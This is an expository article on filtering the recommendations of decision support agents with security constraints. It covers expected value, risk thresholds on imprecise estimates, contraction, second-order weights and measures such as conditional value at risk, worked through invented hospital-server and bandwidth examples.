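# Enforcing security constraints on the actions that decision support agents recommend

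## Decision support agents and the filter on their recommendations

A decision support agent is a program that evaluates possible actions and recommends one or more of them to a decision maker. The decision maker, a person or another program, then chooses an action. Researchers have designed such programs to help clinicians classify brain tumours, to run the heating in a laboratory building and to propose responses to cyberattacks.

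Some actions score well but should not be recommended because they carry too much risk or break a rule. A security constraint is a condition that an action must meet before the agent may recommend it, whatever the action's expected value. The filter is the component that checks each candidate action against these constraints and accepts or rejects it.

### From a list of candidates to a decision

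*Artificial Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Intelligent Buildings* (Boman, Davidsson and Younes, 2013), a 1999 conference paper that went online later, describes an early design, software for controlling the lamps and radiators of Villa Wega, a three-storey research laboratory in Ronneby, Sweden. Each room had its own program, called a room agent, which was meant to save energy while keeping people comfortable. The meeting room was 16°C when empty. Before a meeting, its agent had to choose one of four ways to adjust the temperature without knowing what the outdoor temperature would be.

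The room agent sent the problem to a separate program that the researchers called a pronouncer. The pronouncer held a template for this type of decision. The room agent filled in the values, and the pronouncer calculated which of the four actions was best and returned it. Even the slowest software the researchers tested took less than ten milliseconds. This mattered because many in the field at the time doubted that formal decision analysis was fast enough to keep up with events.

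Here the pronouncer is the decision support agent and the room agent is the decision maker. This can be confusing because papers from the 1990s often use "agent" for the party that receives the advice. In Boman and colleagues' design, the pronouncer would normally return the action with the highest expected utility, but it could instead use norms to filter the actions it advised, or apply constraints that represented aversion to risk. Anybody in the room could still override the software's decision about the lights by using the switch.

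In general, the agent lists candidate actions and scores each one. The filter checks every candidate against the constraints and removes those that fail. The agent then ranks the remaining actions and recommends the top one or a short list. The decision maker accepts one or rejects them all.

Designers can also put the filter later, after an action has been chosen and just before another program carries it out. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls actually check, points out that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. A filter on the list of recommendations therefore does not check a command that the agent issues by another route.

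### Expected value, and why one might exclude first

Most decision support rests on expected value. Ekenberg, Boman and Linnerooth-Bayer (1997), in *Catastrophic Risk Evaluation*, define it for an action $A_i$ as

$$EV(A_i)=\sum_j p_{ij}\,V(c_{ij})$$

where the $c_{ij}$ are the possible consequences of the action, $p_{ij}$ is the probability of each consequence if somebody takes the action, and $V(c_{ij})$ is its value. When $V$ measures how much the decision maker cares about an outcome, rather than an amount of money, the usual name is expected utility. The standard rule is to take the action with the highest total.

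Suppose one action is certain to yield a value of 0.80, while a second yields 0.90 with probability 0.95 and nothing with probability 0.05. The second has an expected value of 0.855, so the expected-value rule selects it. That is the right choice if "nothing" means a late invoice, but if it means a hospital ward without its records, many people would want the second action excluded before any expected values are compared.

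A defender of expected value can reasonably reply that the numbers were wrong. An outcome that bad should have a value of, say, −20 rather than 0, which lowers the second action's total to −0.145, so the agent no longer recommends it. More generally, the shape of a utility function can express caution. A risk-averse decision maker would give up part of a gamble's average payout for certainty, and a suitable function reproduces that preference without a separate constraint.

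Catastrophes are rare, so the historical record often holds too few of them for a reliable estimate, and Ekenberg and colleagues argue that precise figures can then mislead and do harm. In the example, with the −20 unchanged, the second action scores 0.7955 if the probability of disaster is 0.5 per cent, which is below the safe action's score, but 0.8164 if the probability is 0.4 per cent, which is above it. Hardly any real record of rare disasters could distinguish between those two probabilities.

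A limit on the probability of a catastrophe still requires someone to estimate that probability, so this difficulty remains. But nobody has to put a number on how bad the catastrophe would be, and the estimate can be rough. If it is only a range, one can check whether the whole range lies under the limit.

Ekenberg and colleagues also argue from how people judge risk. In the studies they cite, managers define risk by how bad the outcome is rather than by a weighted average, and most people cannot distinguish probabilities between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. Such people can state a threshold. This argument is weaker than the one about data, because it gives a reason to let managers express their worries as limits but doesn't show whether the worries are sensible. Their third argument, that the axioms usually offered in support of maximising expected utility are too weak to imply it, contradicts what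 they describe as general agreement.

What they propose is modest, though. No evaluation rule is perfect, they write, and maximising expected utility is at least as good as many of its rivals, so the sensible course is to keep it and put constraints in front of it. With $F$ for the set of actions that survive the filter, the recommendation becomes

$$A^{*}=\underset{A_i\in F}{\arg\max}\;EV(A_i),\qquad F=\{A_i : A_i \text{ meets every security constraint}\}$$

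An action excluded from $F$ stays excluded however high its score. This distinguishes a constraint from a penalty, which a large enough benefit can always outweigh. Excluding actions before maximising also means that the agent can fall back on the next-best action in $F$ when its top-scoring action is not allowed. If it maximised first and then checked only the winner, it would have nothing to recommend when that action failed.

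The best action in $F$ can never score higher than the best action on the full list, and sometimes it scores a good deal lower. These are the agent's own scores, however, and they may be wrong. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives evidence that simple checks on an agent's actions can increase the number of tasks it completes, because they stop database changes that would silently have made the task impossible to finish. A hard limit is also crude. With a ceiling of 0.10, a probability of 0.099 passes and 0.101 fails, although the difference is too small to justify treating them so differently.

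### Two meanings of "security constraint"

The idea of imposing security constraints on the advice of software agents goes back to *Imposing security constraints on agent-based decision support* (Ekenberg, Danielson and Boman, 1997), published in the May 1997 issue of *Decision Support Systems*. The issue opens with a short piece by Andrew Whinston on intelligent agents as a basis for decision support, followed by this paper and others on agents for strategic planning, coordinating software projects and sharing knowledge (dblp, *Decision Support Systems, Volume 20*, 1997). The paper considers a decision maker, human or machine, who chooses from a finite set of strategies after receiving reports from other agents and may want to exclude strategies whose risk exceeds some threshold.

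"Security" in that title means safety from bad outcomes and has nothing to do with passwords or intruders. A security constraint is therefore a limit on risk.

Computer scientists who work on access to data use "security constraint" in a different sense, to mean a rule about who may do what. *An Adaptive Security Model for Multi-agent Systems*, presented by Xiao, Peet and colleagues in 2007, sets out such constraints for HealthAgents, a planned decision support system for diagnosing brain tumours. Many tumour types are so rare that the system had to draw on patients from many hospitals, each with its own obligations about privacy and consent. Every policy names a subject (the clinician, with a role and an organisation), an operation, a context and a resource. A clinician gets a patient's data only with access rights to it. If a hospital keeps one of its classifiers (programs that sort tumours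 into types) private, only local clinicians can run it, unless the hospital has agreed to share it.

A filter applies a permission rule using facts about who is asking, for what and under which circumstances, without estimating any probabilities. A risk limit requires an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so it fails when that estimate is poor. A permission rule fails when its author forgot a case or the system has the facts wrong. An action can easily satisfy the permission rule but exceed the risk limit, or the reverse. A junior clinician's request to see a stranger's scan may carry almost no risk to anyone's health and still be forbidden, while a surgeon may have full authority to order a procedure that is far too dangerous.

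For the filter the difference matters less than one might expect, because both types of constraint do their work by removing candidates. If $F_{\text{risk}}$ holds the actions within the risk limits and $F_{\text{rule}}$ those that the rules permit, the agent may recommend only what lies in both:

$$F=F_{\text{risk}}\cap F_{\text{rule}}$$

The Villa Wega pronouncer could have included both. Boman developed the part concerned with rules in another 1999 design, in which software agents take advice from a normative decision module. Norms, which are rules for the whole group of agents, act as global constraints on the module's evaluations, and further constraints can apply to individual agents. The module therefore never suggests an action that violates a norm. Boman chose this design partly because the best action for one agent can be bad for the group. The guarantee covers only what the module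 suggests, and the design assumes that the agents follow the advice.

Agents built on large language models raise the question again, because the model selects actions, such as sending a payment or changing a database, that other software may carry out without a person's involvement. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) found 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for such agents, and judged monitoring during operation the most mature enforcement method. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes several of the systems, including one that compiles a company's written policies into executable checks.

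*ActGov* (2026) presents a filter that intercepts each action the model proposes and permits it only if the action falls within the current task's permissions and violates no security policy.

A limit on risk is at the centre of the filter that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, built for agents that rely on stored memories. Let $R$ be the expected loss from going ahead and $H$ the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The filter admits the action only if

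$$R\le\min\{\delta,\kappa\}\quad\text{and}\quad H\le\epsilon$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost of doing nothing and $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable probability of harm. Their illustration is a shipping address that the agent stored sixty days ago. It is good enough for sending routine documents. For a valuable parcel the agent should confirm it first, and should decline to ship if it cannot, although the address and its age are the same in both cases.

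### An invented example: the hospital server

The example used from here on is invented, as are all its numbers, but people do build advisers of this type. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) describes incident response as selecting a sequence of actions that returns a network to a secure and working state after an attack, often using only logs and alerts. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), a language model supports security operators by generating several candidate actions, and the system selects the one least likely to be based on something the model made up.

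In the invented case, an alert suggests that an intruder has got into a server that a hospital's wards depend on. A decision support agent considers four responses, and the technician on duty decides which to take. Each response has a score from 0 to 1 for its expected value, and an interval for the probability that it leads to a loss of clinical service. Watching and waiting also has such an interval, since the intruder might bring the server down. The hospital has set one security constraint: the probability of a loss of clinical service must not exceed 0.10.

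| Response | Score | Probability of cutting clinical service | Upper end within 0.10? | Lower end within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the server and restore it from backup | 0.85 | 0.12 to 0.30 | No | No |
| Isolate the server from the network | 0.80 | 0.06 to 0.12 | No | Yes |
| Reset the users' credentials | 0.65 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Keep watching | 0.40 | 0.02 to 0.20 | No | Yes |

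With no filter, the adviser recommends the wipe. A strict filter compares the upper end of each interval with the limit, and only the credential reset passes, so the technician sees a single option with a score of 0.65. A lenient filter compares the lower end and rejects only the wipe, so the adviser recommends isolation, which scores 0.80.

So the recommendation depends on which end of the interval the filter uses, even when the limit and the estimates stay the same. Neither choice is obviously right. The lenient filter allows isolation to be recommended even though the true probability could be 0.12, which is above the hospital's limit. The strict filter rejects isolation even though two thirds of the interval lies below the limit. If the true probability is 0.07, for example, that rejection is a false alarm, because isolation would have been acceptable. By the adviser's own scores, the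 action recommended under the strict filter scores 0.20 lower than the one recommended with no filter, and the action recommended under the lenient filter scores 0.05 lower.

The example gives each response a single score to keep the arithmetic readable. Expected value depends on the probabilities of the outcomes, so when a probability is known only as an interval, the score should be an interval too.

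A permission rule would apply to the same list. If hospital policy allowed only the identity management team to reset credentials and nobody from that team was on duty, the lenient filter would still recommend isolation, while the strict filter would leave the technician with an empty list.

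## Excluding actions by thresholds on value and probability

The hospital's limit applied to one bad outcome, with one interval for its probability. But usually several agents have views on each action, those views conflict, and other agents have no view. Ekenberg and colleagues designed their 1997 theory for this situation. In it, the decision maker weighs both what the agents report and how credible each agent is.

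Danielson's doctoral thesis, *Computational Decision Analysis* (1997), provides the underlying methods. An appendix written with Boman and Ekenberg applies them to agents' reports and works through a numerical example.

### Reports as linear constraints

Each agent values the strategies on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not have to give exact figures. It can report that a strategy is worth between 0.50 and 0.70, at most 0.70, or no less than another strategy, or it can decline to comment. The decision maker describes each agent's credibility in similarly imprecise terms.

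Software then turns every statement into linear inequalities. Write $v_{ik}$ for the value of strategy $S_i$ according to agent $k$, and $c_k$ for that agent's credibility. Typical constraints are

$$0.50\le v_{11}\le 0.70,\qquad v_{13}-v_{23}\ge 0,\qquad 0.20\le c_1\le 0.90,\qquad \sum_k c_k=1$$

The strategies, the credibility constraints and the report constraints together make up an agent decision frame. A solution is a full set of exact numbers that satisfies every constraint at once. If no solution exists, the statements contradict each other and somebody has to revise them. If many exist, which is the normal case, the overall value of a strategy,

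$$E(S_i)=\sum_k c_k\,v_{ik}$$

is a range and not a number.

Words such as "probable" must be translated into numerical ranges before they can enter the frame. Ekenberg and Danielson's *Handling Imprecise Information in Risk Management*, a 1995 paper that extended a risk procedure used at the Swedish telephone company Telia, translates "probable" as a probability between 50 and 90 per cent. The 1997 report on catastrophic risk by Ekenberg and colleagues translates it as 5 to 60 per cent. Both ranges are only illustrations, but if the limit were 65 per cent, a "probable" disaster would exceed it under the first translation but not the second. Ekenberg and Danielson suggest that the analyst can vary the translation and see whether the result changes.

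*Computational Decision Analysis* acknowledges that requiring credibilities to sum to one is also awkward. They must sum to one even if no agent deserves any trust or all of them are excellent, so they are only relative weights. A limit on the weight behind unfavorable reports is therefore a limit on their share of the total, and adding five agents with favorable reports can make the share behind one accurate warning too small to exceed the limit.

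### Four agents and three uses of bandwidth

In the appendix's example, a decision maker must manage a communications resource. It can keep all time slots open for negotiation, allocate a fixed amount of bandwidth to high-volume users, or lease some bandwidth to neighbouring systems. Four agents report as follows.

| Agent | Credibility | Keep slots open | Fixed allocation | Lease out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
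| 1 | 0.20 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.70 | At least 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.70 | No opinion |
| 3 | 0.20 to 0.70 | No less than fixed allocation | No figure | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| 4 | At most 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.70 | At most 0.70, and no less than leasing | No figure |

The constraints narrow some of these intervals. Agent 1's maximum credibility drops from 0.90 to 0.70 because the other three agents' credibilities total at least 0.30. Agent 4 gave no figure for leasing, but it values leasing no higher than fixed allocation, which it puts at 0.70 or less, so its value for leasing lies between 0 and 0.70. Where an agent has no opinion, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

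For a first ranking, take a central credibility for each agent (0.347, 0.159, 0.347 and 0.147) and the midpoint of each value interval. Keeping the slots open then scores

$$0.347(0.60)+0.159(0.30)+0.347(0.50)+0.147(0.60)=0.518$$

Fixed allocation scores 0.451 and leasing scores 0.565, so leasing leads.

### Comparing strategies, and contraction

The lead depends on a lot of guessing at midpoints. The theory instead looks at the difference between two strategies over every solution:

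$$\Delta_{ij}=\sum_k c_k\,(v_{ik}-v_{jk})$$

Comparing differences is better than comparing the two ranges separately, because the same credibilities have to apply to both strategies. If the smallest possible difference is zero or more, $S_i$ strongly dominates $S_j$, and the decision maker can drop $S_j$. If the smallest difference is negative but the average of the smallest and largest differences is zero or more, the dominance is "marked". If only the largest difference is zero or more, it is "weak".

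Linear programming, the standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, can find these extremes when only the probabilities are uncertain. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) describes that case, in which intervals for probabilities yield an interval of expected utility for each act. When values are uncertain too, the expression contains products of unknowns. Danielson's thesis gives conditions under which linear programming still works, and a slower method for the other cases.

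For leasing against open slots, the difference runs from −0.58 to 0.72. Leasing markedly dominates open slots but is far from strongly dominating them. This is typical because honestly stated intervals are wide, so a rule that drops only strongly dominated strategies will often drop nothing.

Contraction is the proposed way out. The argument for it is that people who are encouraged to be imprecise tend to set the ends of their intervals generously, so values near the ends are less reliable than values near the middle. The software therefore shrinks all the intervals together towards their central points and watches when the comparison becomes clear. For an interval $[a,b]$ with central point $r$, a contraction of degree $\pi$ gives

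$$[\,a+\pi(r-a),\;\; b+\pi(r-b)\,]$$

At $\pi=0$ the interval keeps its full width, and at $\pi=1$ only $r$ remains. In the bandwidth example, the thesis first trims each credibility interval so that the central point is in the middle. The lowest possible value of keeping the slots open is then 0.166 with no contraction, 0.322 at 40 per cent and 0.458 at 80 per cent. Leasing strongly dominates keeping the slots open only after the trimmed intervals have shrunk by about 92 per cent, so its lead at the midpoints is fragile.

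Shrinking everything at once avoids testing every combination of inputs separately, which quickly becomes impractical. The degree of contraction indicates little more than how steady one result is relative to another, and it is not a probability. A result that holds from 30 per cent contraction onwards is steadier than one that needs 90 per cent.

Contraction can reverse a preference. In one example in the thesis, the first option is worth 0.40 to 0.55, the second is worth 0.35 to 0.50, and the first minus the second lies between −0.10 and 0.05. Over the full intervals the second option is ahead, because −0.10 is further from zero than 0.05. At the central points the first is ahead by 0.05. The second has marked dominance below 33 per cent contraction, and the first has strong dominance above about 67 per cent. An analyst who reported only one degree of contraction could therefore support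 either option, depending on the degree chosen.

### Security levels

None of this excludes a strategy for being dangerous. A security level does. *Computational Decision Analysis* defines it first for outcomes with exact probabilities and then carries the whole apparatus over to agents, with credibilities in the place of probabilities. Strategy $S_i$ violates security level $s$ for value threshold $t$ when

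$$\sum_{k\in K_i}c_k\le 1-s,\qquad K_i=\{k: v_{ik}\ge t\}$$

In other words, a strategy fails when the agents who value it below $t$ hold a combined credibility of $s$ or more. (Another formula in the thesis accepts a total of exactly $s$, so the two disagree at the boundary.)

Applying thresholds can lead to a different choice from maximising expected value. In an example with exact probabilities, one option has an expected value of 0.5325 and another 0.4775, but the first has a 10 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.05. A security level that allows at most a 5 per cent chance of an outcome worth less than 0.10 excludes the first option, so the second is chosen.

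When estimates are given as intervals, a cautious decision maker finds the largest credibility that bad reports could have. This calculation doesn't multiply variables together, so it is a linear programming problem and is easier than calculating expected value.

The value threshold in the bandwidth example is 0.10. No agent reported a value below 0.10, but some reports could include lower values because the agent gave no lower bound. The table lists these reports and how much credibility they could have in the worst case.

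| Strategy | Value at the central points | Agents whose value could be below 0.10 | Largest joint credibility, full intervals | Largest joint credibility, trimmed intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep slots open | 0.518 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.494 |
| Fixed allocation | 0.451 | 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lease out | 0.565 | 2 and 4 | 0.60 | 0.512 |

Leasing looks like the safest of the three actions when judged on the full intervals. Any limit strict enough to exclude it would also exclude keeping the slots open.

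Trimming the intervals changes the order. Agent 3's credibility, with a central point of 0.347, then ranges from 0.20 to 0.494 instead of up to 0.70, and a limit of 0.50 would admit only the open slots. But 0.494 and 0.512 are less than 0.02 apart, and the order comes from the trimming, not from the agents' reports. Contraction also favours the open slots over leasing, but for a similarly weak reason. The possible bad report on open slots disappears at 20 per cent, while agent 4's possible bad report on leasing lasts until about 29 per cent.

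### Risk constraints on outcomes

A security level uses one threshold for value and one for probability or credibility. Ekenberg and colleagues generalise this in the report on catastrophic risk and call the result a risk constraint. *General risk constraints* (Ekenberg, Boman and Linnerooth-Bayer, 2001) later presented the idea in a journal of risk research. Here the uncertain quantities are the values and probabilities of outcomes.

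In the simplest case, which uses two thresholds, a strategy is undesirable if it has an outcome with a value below 0.10 and a probability above 0.15. Anyone can check this when the values and probabilities are exact numbers, but when they are intervals, the rule must also specify how to treat an outcome that may or may not cross the thresholds.

In the report's example, a company considers buying protective equipment. Management rejects a strategy if any of its consequences could be worth less than 0.45 and could have a probability above 0.65. Management estimates the value of one consequence of the purchase at 0.40 to 0.60 and its probability at 0.20 to 0.70. Each interval extends 0.05 past its threshold, so the strategy fails. It would pass if the lower end of the value interval rose to 0.45 or the upper end of the probability interval fell to 0.65.

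The general definition links a set of acceptable values to a set of acceptable probabilities. Let $s(V)$ be all the value assignments that fit the decision maker's statements and $s(P)$ all the probability assignments that fit. A risk constraint $S$ consists of pairs $(\alpha,\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is a condition on values and $\beta$ a condition on probabilities. The constraint is violated when, for some pair,

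$$s(V)\not\subseteq\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad s(P)\not\subseteq\beta$$

To pass, a strategy needs one of two guarantees for every pair: the outcome is certainly good enough, or it is certainly improbable enough.

This form has the advantage that it can add up the probabilities of several bad outcomes. Two disasters with a probability of 0.08 each would individually pass a limit of 0.10, although together they reach 0.16. In the report's example, two outcomes must not have a combined probability above 0.6 if their values could fall below 0.1. The first has a probability of 0.1 to 0.7 and a value of at most 0.2. The second has a probability of at least 0.3 and no stated value. Both values could be 0, and the probabilities could be 0.6 and 0.4, so the strategy fails the constraint.

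The formula in that example is stricter than the explanation that goes with it. According to the explanation, the probabilities should be added when all the outcomes in the group are bad. The formula has

$$\alpha=\{v_{11}\ge 0.1 \text{ and } v_{12}\ge 0.1\}$$

and a value assignment falls outside this set as soon as one of the two outcomes is bad. Suppose the second outcome were certainly worth 0.9. The formula would still add its probability to that of the bad one, and would still reject the strategy. Replacing "and" with "or" fixes this. The published example gives the same answer either way, which may be why the slip is easy to miss, but software that copied the formula would produce false alarms.

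The limit can also vary with severity. The report uses the function $g(x)=x+0.3$ and requires, for each $x$ from 0 to 0.7, that an outcome worth $x$ or less have a probability below $g(x)$. An outcome worth 0 must therefore have a probability below 0.3, and one worth 0.2 must have a probability below 0.5. In the example, the probability can be as high as 0.7 and the value as low as 0. At $x=0.1$ the limit is 0.4, which a value of 0 with a probability of 0.5 violates.

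A sliding limit of this type partly corrects a flaw of single thresholds, which treat an outcome just below the line the same as a total disaster. Tail-loss measures address this flaw differently, by averaging over the worst outcomes.

Other constraints in the report have little to do with thresholds in the ordinary sense. One allows a very bad outcome if another outcome of the same strategy is certain to be very good. Another requires that a better outcome be at least as probable as a worse one. A third, concerned with fairness, rejects a strategy that concentrates a high risk on fewer than 100 people. The form can express almost any rule about which combinations of value and probability are tolerable, but it does not help in choosing one.

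### When a possible violation is enough

All these examples reject a strategy because some permitted numbers would break the constraint. The numbers do not have to be likely. For a single outcome with value between $v^-$ and $v^+$ and probability between $p^-$ and $p^+$, and with thresholds $r$ for value and $q$ for probability, the two possible readings are:

$$\text{possible violation: } v^-<r \text{ and } p^+>q$$

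$$\text{certain violation: } v^+<r \text{ and } p^->q$$

The protective equipment may violate its constraint, but this is not certain. The strict filter on the hospital server rejected isolation on the first reading, and the lenient filter allowed it on the second.

If possible violations count, an outcome that nobody has described will often violate a constraint, because it can have any value and any probability that the other constraints leave open. In one of the report's frames, a strategy has three outcomes, and no outcome worth less than 0.1 may have a probability above 0.3. The statements put the first outcome's probability between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second's at 0.5 or more. There are no statements about the third outcome, so its value could be 0, and its probability could be 0.4 if the other two had their lowest probabilities. The strategy would therefore fail because of the third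 outcome even if somebody made the first harmless.

A second strategy in that frame has two outcomes and no statements about either, so it fails too. In a later version of the example, the decision maker adds that the second outcome is worth at least 0.1 and that the first is worth no less than the second. The strategy then passes, even though nobody has estimated its probabilities or put a number on the first outcome's value.

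This can be sensible where an unexamined action could be ruinous, because it puts the burden of evidence on whoever proposes the action. But it favours familiar, well-documented actions over new ones, and over safe ones with less documentation. It also gives agents an incentive to report narrower intervals than they can justify so that their proposals are accepted, which is the false precision that the theory was meant to discourage. If every option has gaps in its description, the filter may reject them all, and the decision maker then needs a fallback rule.

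Ekenberg and colleagues criticise a rival method, which picks the option with the best worst-case expected utility, because it relies on the ends of the intervals, where the numbers seem least reliable. But their own risk constraint relies on the same ends. They propose contraction as a remedy here too, so that the analyst can see how quickly a violation disappears. For the protective equipment, it disappears at 20 per cent contraction if the central points are the midpoints, because the upper end of the probability has by then fallen to 0.65. A decision maker would probably want to know that the violation is this weak before giving up the equipment.

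### The dispute with expected utility

The reasons for using constraints include the shortage of data on catastrophes and the trouble people have with precise probabilities. A further argument is that expected utility cannot express every reasonable attitude to risk. Its defenders usually start from the certainty equivalent $x_{ce}$, the sure amount that is worth as much to the decision maker as the gamble:

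$$u(x_{ce})=\sum_j p_j\,u(x_j),\qquad \text{risk premium}=\sum_j p_j x_j-x_{ce}$$

The premium is positive for somebody who is averse to risk and negative for somebody who seeks it. A patient who spends their last money on a lottery ticket, because only the prize would pay for life-saving treatment, has a negative premium, and the theory can describe even that choice as rational. Ekenberg and colleagues accept this example but still hold that no utility function can represent every attitude to risk.

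The best-known evidence is a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais, which *Computational Decision Analysis* gives with updated sums. In the first choice, A pays \$10 million for sure, and B pays \$50 million with probability 0.10, \$10 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second, C pays \$10 million with probability 0.11, D pays \$50 million with probability 0.10, and both otherwise pay nothing. Many people choose A and D. Writing $u_0$, $u_{10}$ and $u_{50}$ for the utilities of the three prizes, preferring A to B means

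$$0.11\,u_{10}>0.10\,u_{50}+0.01\,u_0$$

and preferring D to C means exactly the opposite. No utility function fits both.

A security level does fit both choices. Suppose the decision maker accepts only actions with less than a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing. A meets this limit and B doesn't, so the decision maker chooses A. C and D both fall far short of it, and if the decision maker then falls back on expected value, they choose D.

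An expected-utility theorist can answer that this only describes a mistake. Of the people who understood the mathematical argument, up to a third kept their original choices, which suggests that most changed theirs. A theory of how people ought to choose does not have to match what they do before they have thought about it.

The theorist can also go on the attack. Suppose the limit on ruin is a probability of 0.05. Plan A carries a 0.04 risk of ruin and has a higher expected value than plan B, which carries none. Plan A passes and wins. Now let a coin toss come first. On heads the decision maker carries out its plan, and on tails neither plan matters and there is a 0.08 risk of ruin whatever anyone does. Seen from before the toss, plan A has a total risk of

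$$0.5(0.04)+0.5(0.08)=0.06$$

and fails, while plan B has 0.04 and passes. A decision maker who commits before the toss takes B, and one who waits for heads takes A. Nothing that distinguishes the two plans has changed. Expected utility never produces such a reversal.

One can fairly reply that the limit is supposed to control total exposure to ruin, and that the risk on tails is part of the total. In practice, though, whoever designs the filter has to decide how much counts as one decision. Which actions the filter excludes depends on that choice, especially when small risks accumulate over many decisions.

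The expected-utility side has the stronger argument on fairness. The report contrasts a case in which two people out of a thousand face a very high risk of death with a case in which all thousand face a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying together. It describes the expected utilities as equal, although its own figures imply more than 1.8 expected deaths in the first case and 1 in the second. Many people would object to the first case, and a constraint can rule it out. But Linnerooth-Bayer had already argued in 1996 that the theory's supposed indifference to how a risk is spread depends on a narrow reading of it. If people care about the spread, the outcomes can include it, and the utility function can take it into account.

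The deciding argument for constraints is a more practical one, that a separate limit leaves the expected utility rule unchanged and can be read by the person who has to answer for it. Other researchers have instead tried to repair the rule itself by including regret or adjusting the probabilities. According to the philosopher Per-Erik Malmnäs, whose analysis the thesis relies on, these replacement rules at best almost match expected value, and at worst can select an option that is inferior at every threshold of value.

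### Weighting the points of an interval

An interval does not show where in it the true number is likely to be. A filter that counts possible violations therefore treats a strategy that breaks the limit only in one remote corner like one that breaks it almost everywhere. Contraction is a rough correction. A more thorough one is to put a second-order distribution on the interval, which weights each point by how plausible it is.

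The idea is older than its use in risk constraints. *Second Order Probabilities for Uncertain and Conflicting Evidence* (2013) starts from experts whose estimates contradict one another. If the experts' errors are random, their estimates form a distribution over the possible probabilities, and the conclusions come out less imprecise than they would from intervals alone. *Second-Order Risk Constraints in Decision Analysis* (2014) brings such distributions into the rules for excluding strategies. A rule of this type could reject a strategy when

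$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{j:\,v_j<r}p_j>q\Big)>\eta$$

where the outer probability comes from the weights and $\eta$ is the highest acceptable chance of a violation.

For the protective equipment, suppose that every point in each interval has equal weight and that value and probability vary independently. A quarter of the value interval lies below 0.45 and a tenth of the probability interval lies above 0.65, so the chance of a violation is 2.5 per cent. A filter that allowed a 5 per cent chance would now permit the purchase.

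The chance depends heavily on the assumptions. It drops to 0.0025 if the weights form a triangle with its peak at the midpoint, and rises to 0.10 if the weights are equal but low values always go with high probabilities. Someone who could give only an interval may have no grounds for choosing among these assumptions.

Missing information makes the difficulty worse. Suppose nobody knows anything about a strategy, and outcomes worth less than 0.1 may have a total probability of at most 0.3. The strategy fails if any possible violation is enough to exclude it. If every consistent combination of values and probabilities instead gets equal weight, the strategy's chance of violating the limit is about 0.14 when the analyst lists three outcomes and about 0.09 when the analyst divides the same future into ten. If $\eta$ were 0.10, the strategy would therefore pass the filter with the longer list,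 although nobody had learned anything about it.

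## Choosing a measure of risk

Limits on the probability of a bad outcome are much older than software agents. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy advised investors to choose the portfolio least likely to end in disaster, meaning final wealth below a level fixed in advance. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, call this the safety-first principle. It also requires that the investor stay within budget and that expected wealth be at least the disaster level.

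Roy minimised the probability of disaster. A security constraint only caps it, which leaves the agent free to pursue value below the cap. Capping comes from operations research, where Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, introduced it for planning over time under uncertainty. A chance constraint permits violations up to a specified probability, as Charnes and Cooper (1963) explained in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*. With $L_i$ for the loss from action $A_i$, $\ell$ for the largest tolerable loss and $q$ for the limit, the agent solves

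$$\max_i\;EV(A_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(L_i>\ell)\le q$$

A security level on outcomes has the same structure.

Sometimes the agent knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a result $X$. Chebyshev's inequality still bounds the chance of ending at or below a disaster level $d$ that is lower than the mean:

$$\Pr(X\le d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{(\mu-d)^2}$$

*Safety-First Rules under Chance-Constrained Linear Programming* uses inequalities of this type to look for limits that depend little on the shape of the distribution. The resulting bounds are loose, so a filter that relied on them would reject many safe actions. For example, with a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 3 and disaster at 0, the bound on the chance of disaster is 0.09, while the true chance under a normal distribution is about 0.0004.

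### Small losses and ruinous ones

Suppose the technician at the hospital can isolate the server in two ways, each with a 0.04 probability of cutting clinical service. The wards would lose their records for 2 hours if the quick method failed and for 50 hours if the thorough method failed. Both methods satisfy a limit of 0.05 on the probability of an outage, and by that measure they are equally safe.

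The value at risk at level $\alpha$, a standard measure in finance, is the smallest loss that the action stays within with probability at least $\alpha$. Capping it at $\ell$ is the same as imposing a chance constraint with $q=1-\alpha$. At the 95 per cent level, both methods have a value at risk of zero hours, because each has a 96 per cent chance of no outage.

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst $1-\alpha$ share of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to minimise it, often with nothing more than linear programming. It equals

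$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\eta,0)\big]\right\}$$

For a short list of outcomes nobody needs the formula. Start with the worst outcome, add the next worst until the probabilities reach 5 per cent, and take the average. For the two methods this gives

$$\text{quick: }\frac{0.04(2)+0.01(0)}{0.05}=1.6\text{ hours},\qquad \text{thorough: }\frac{0.04(50)+0.01(0)}{0.05}=40\text{ hours}$$

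A limit of 10 hours would accept the quick method and reject the thorough one.

Conditional value at risk also behaves better than value at risk when risks combine. Using the thorough method on two such servers, with independent failures, gives a 0.078 chance of at least one failure. Value at risk is therefore zero for each server but 50 hours for the pair, so two actions that look harmless separately can break a limit together. Conditional value at risk is 40 hours for each server and 51.6 for the pair, so adding the separate figures gives a cautious overestimate of 80 hours.

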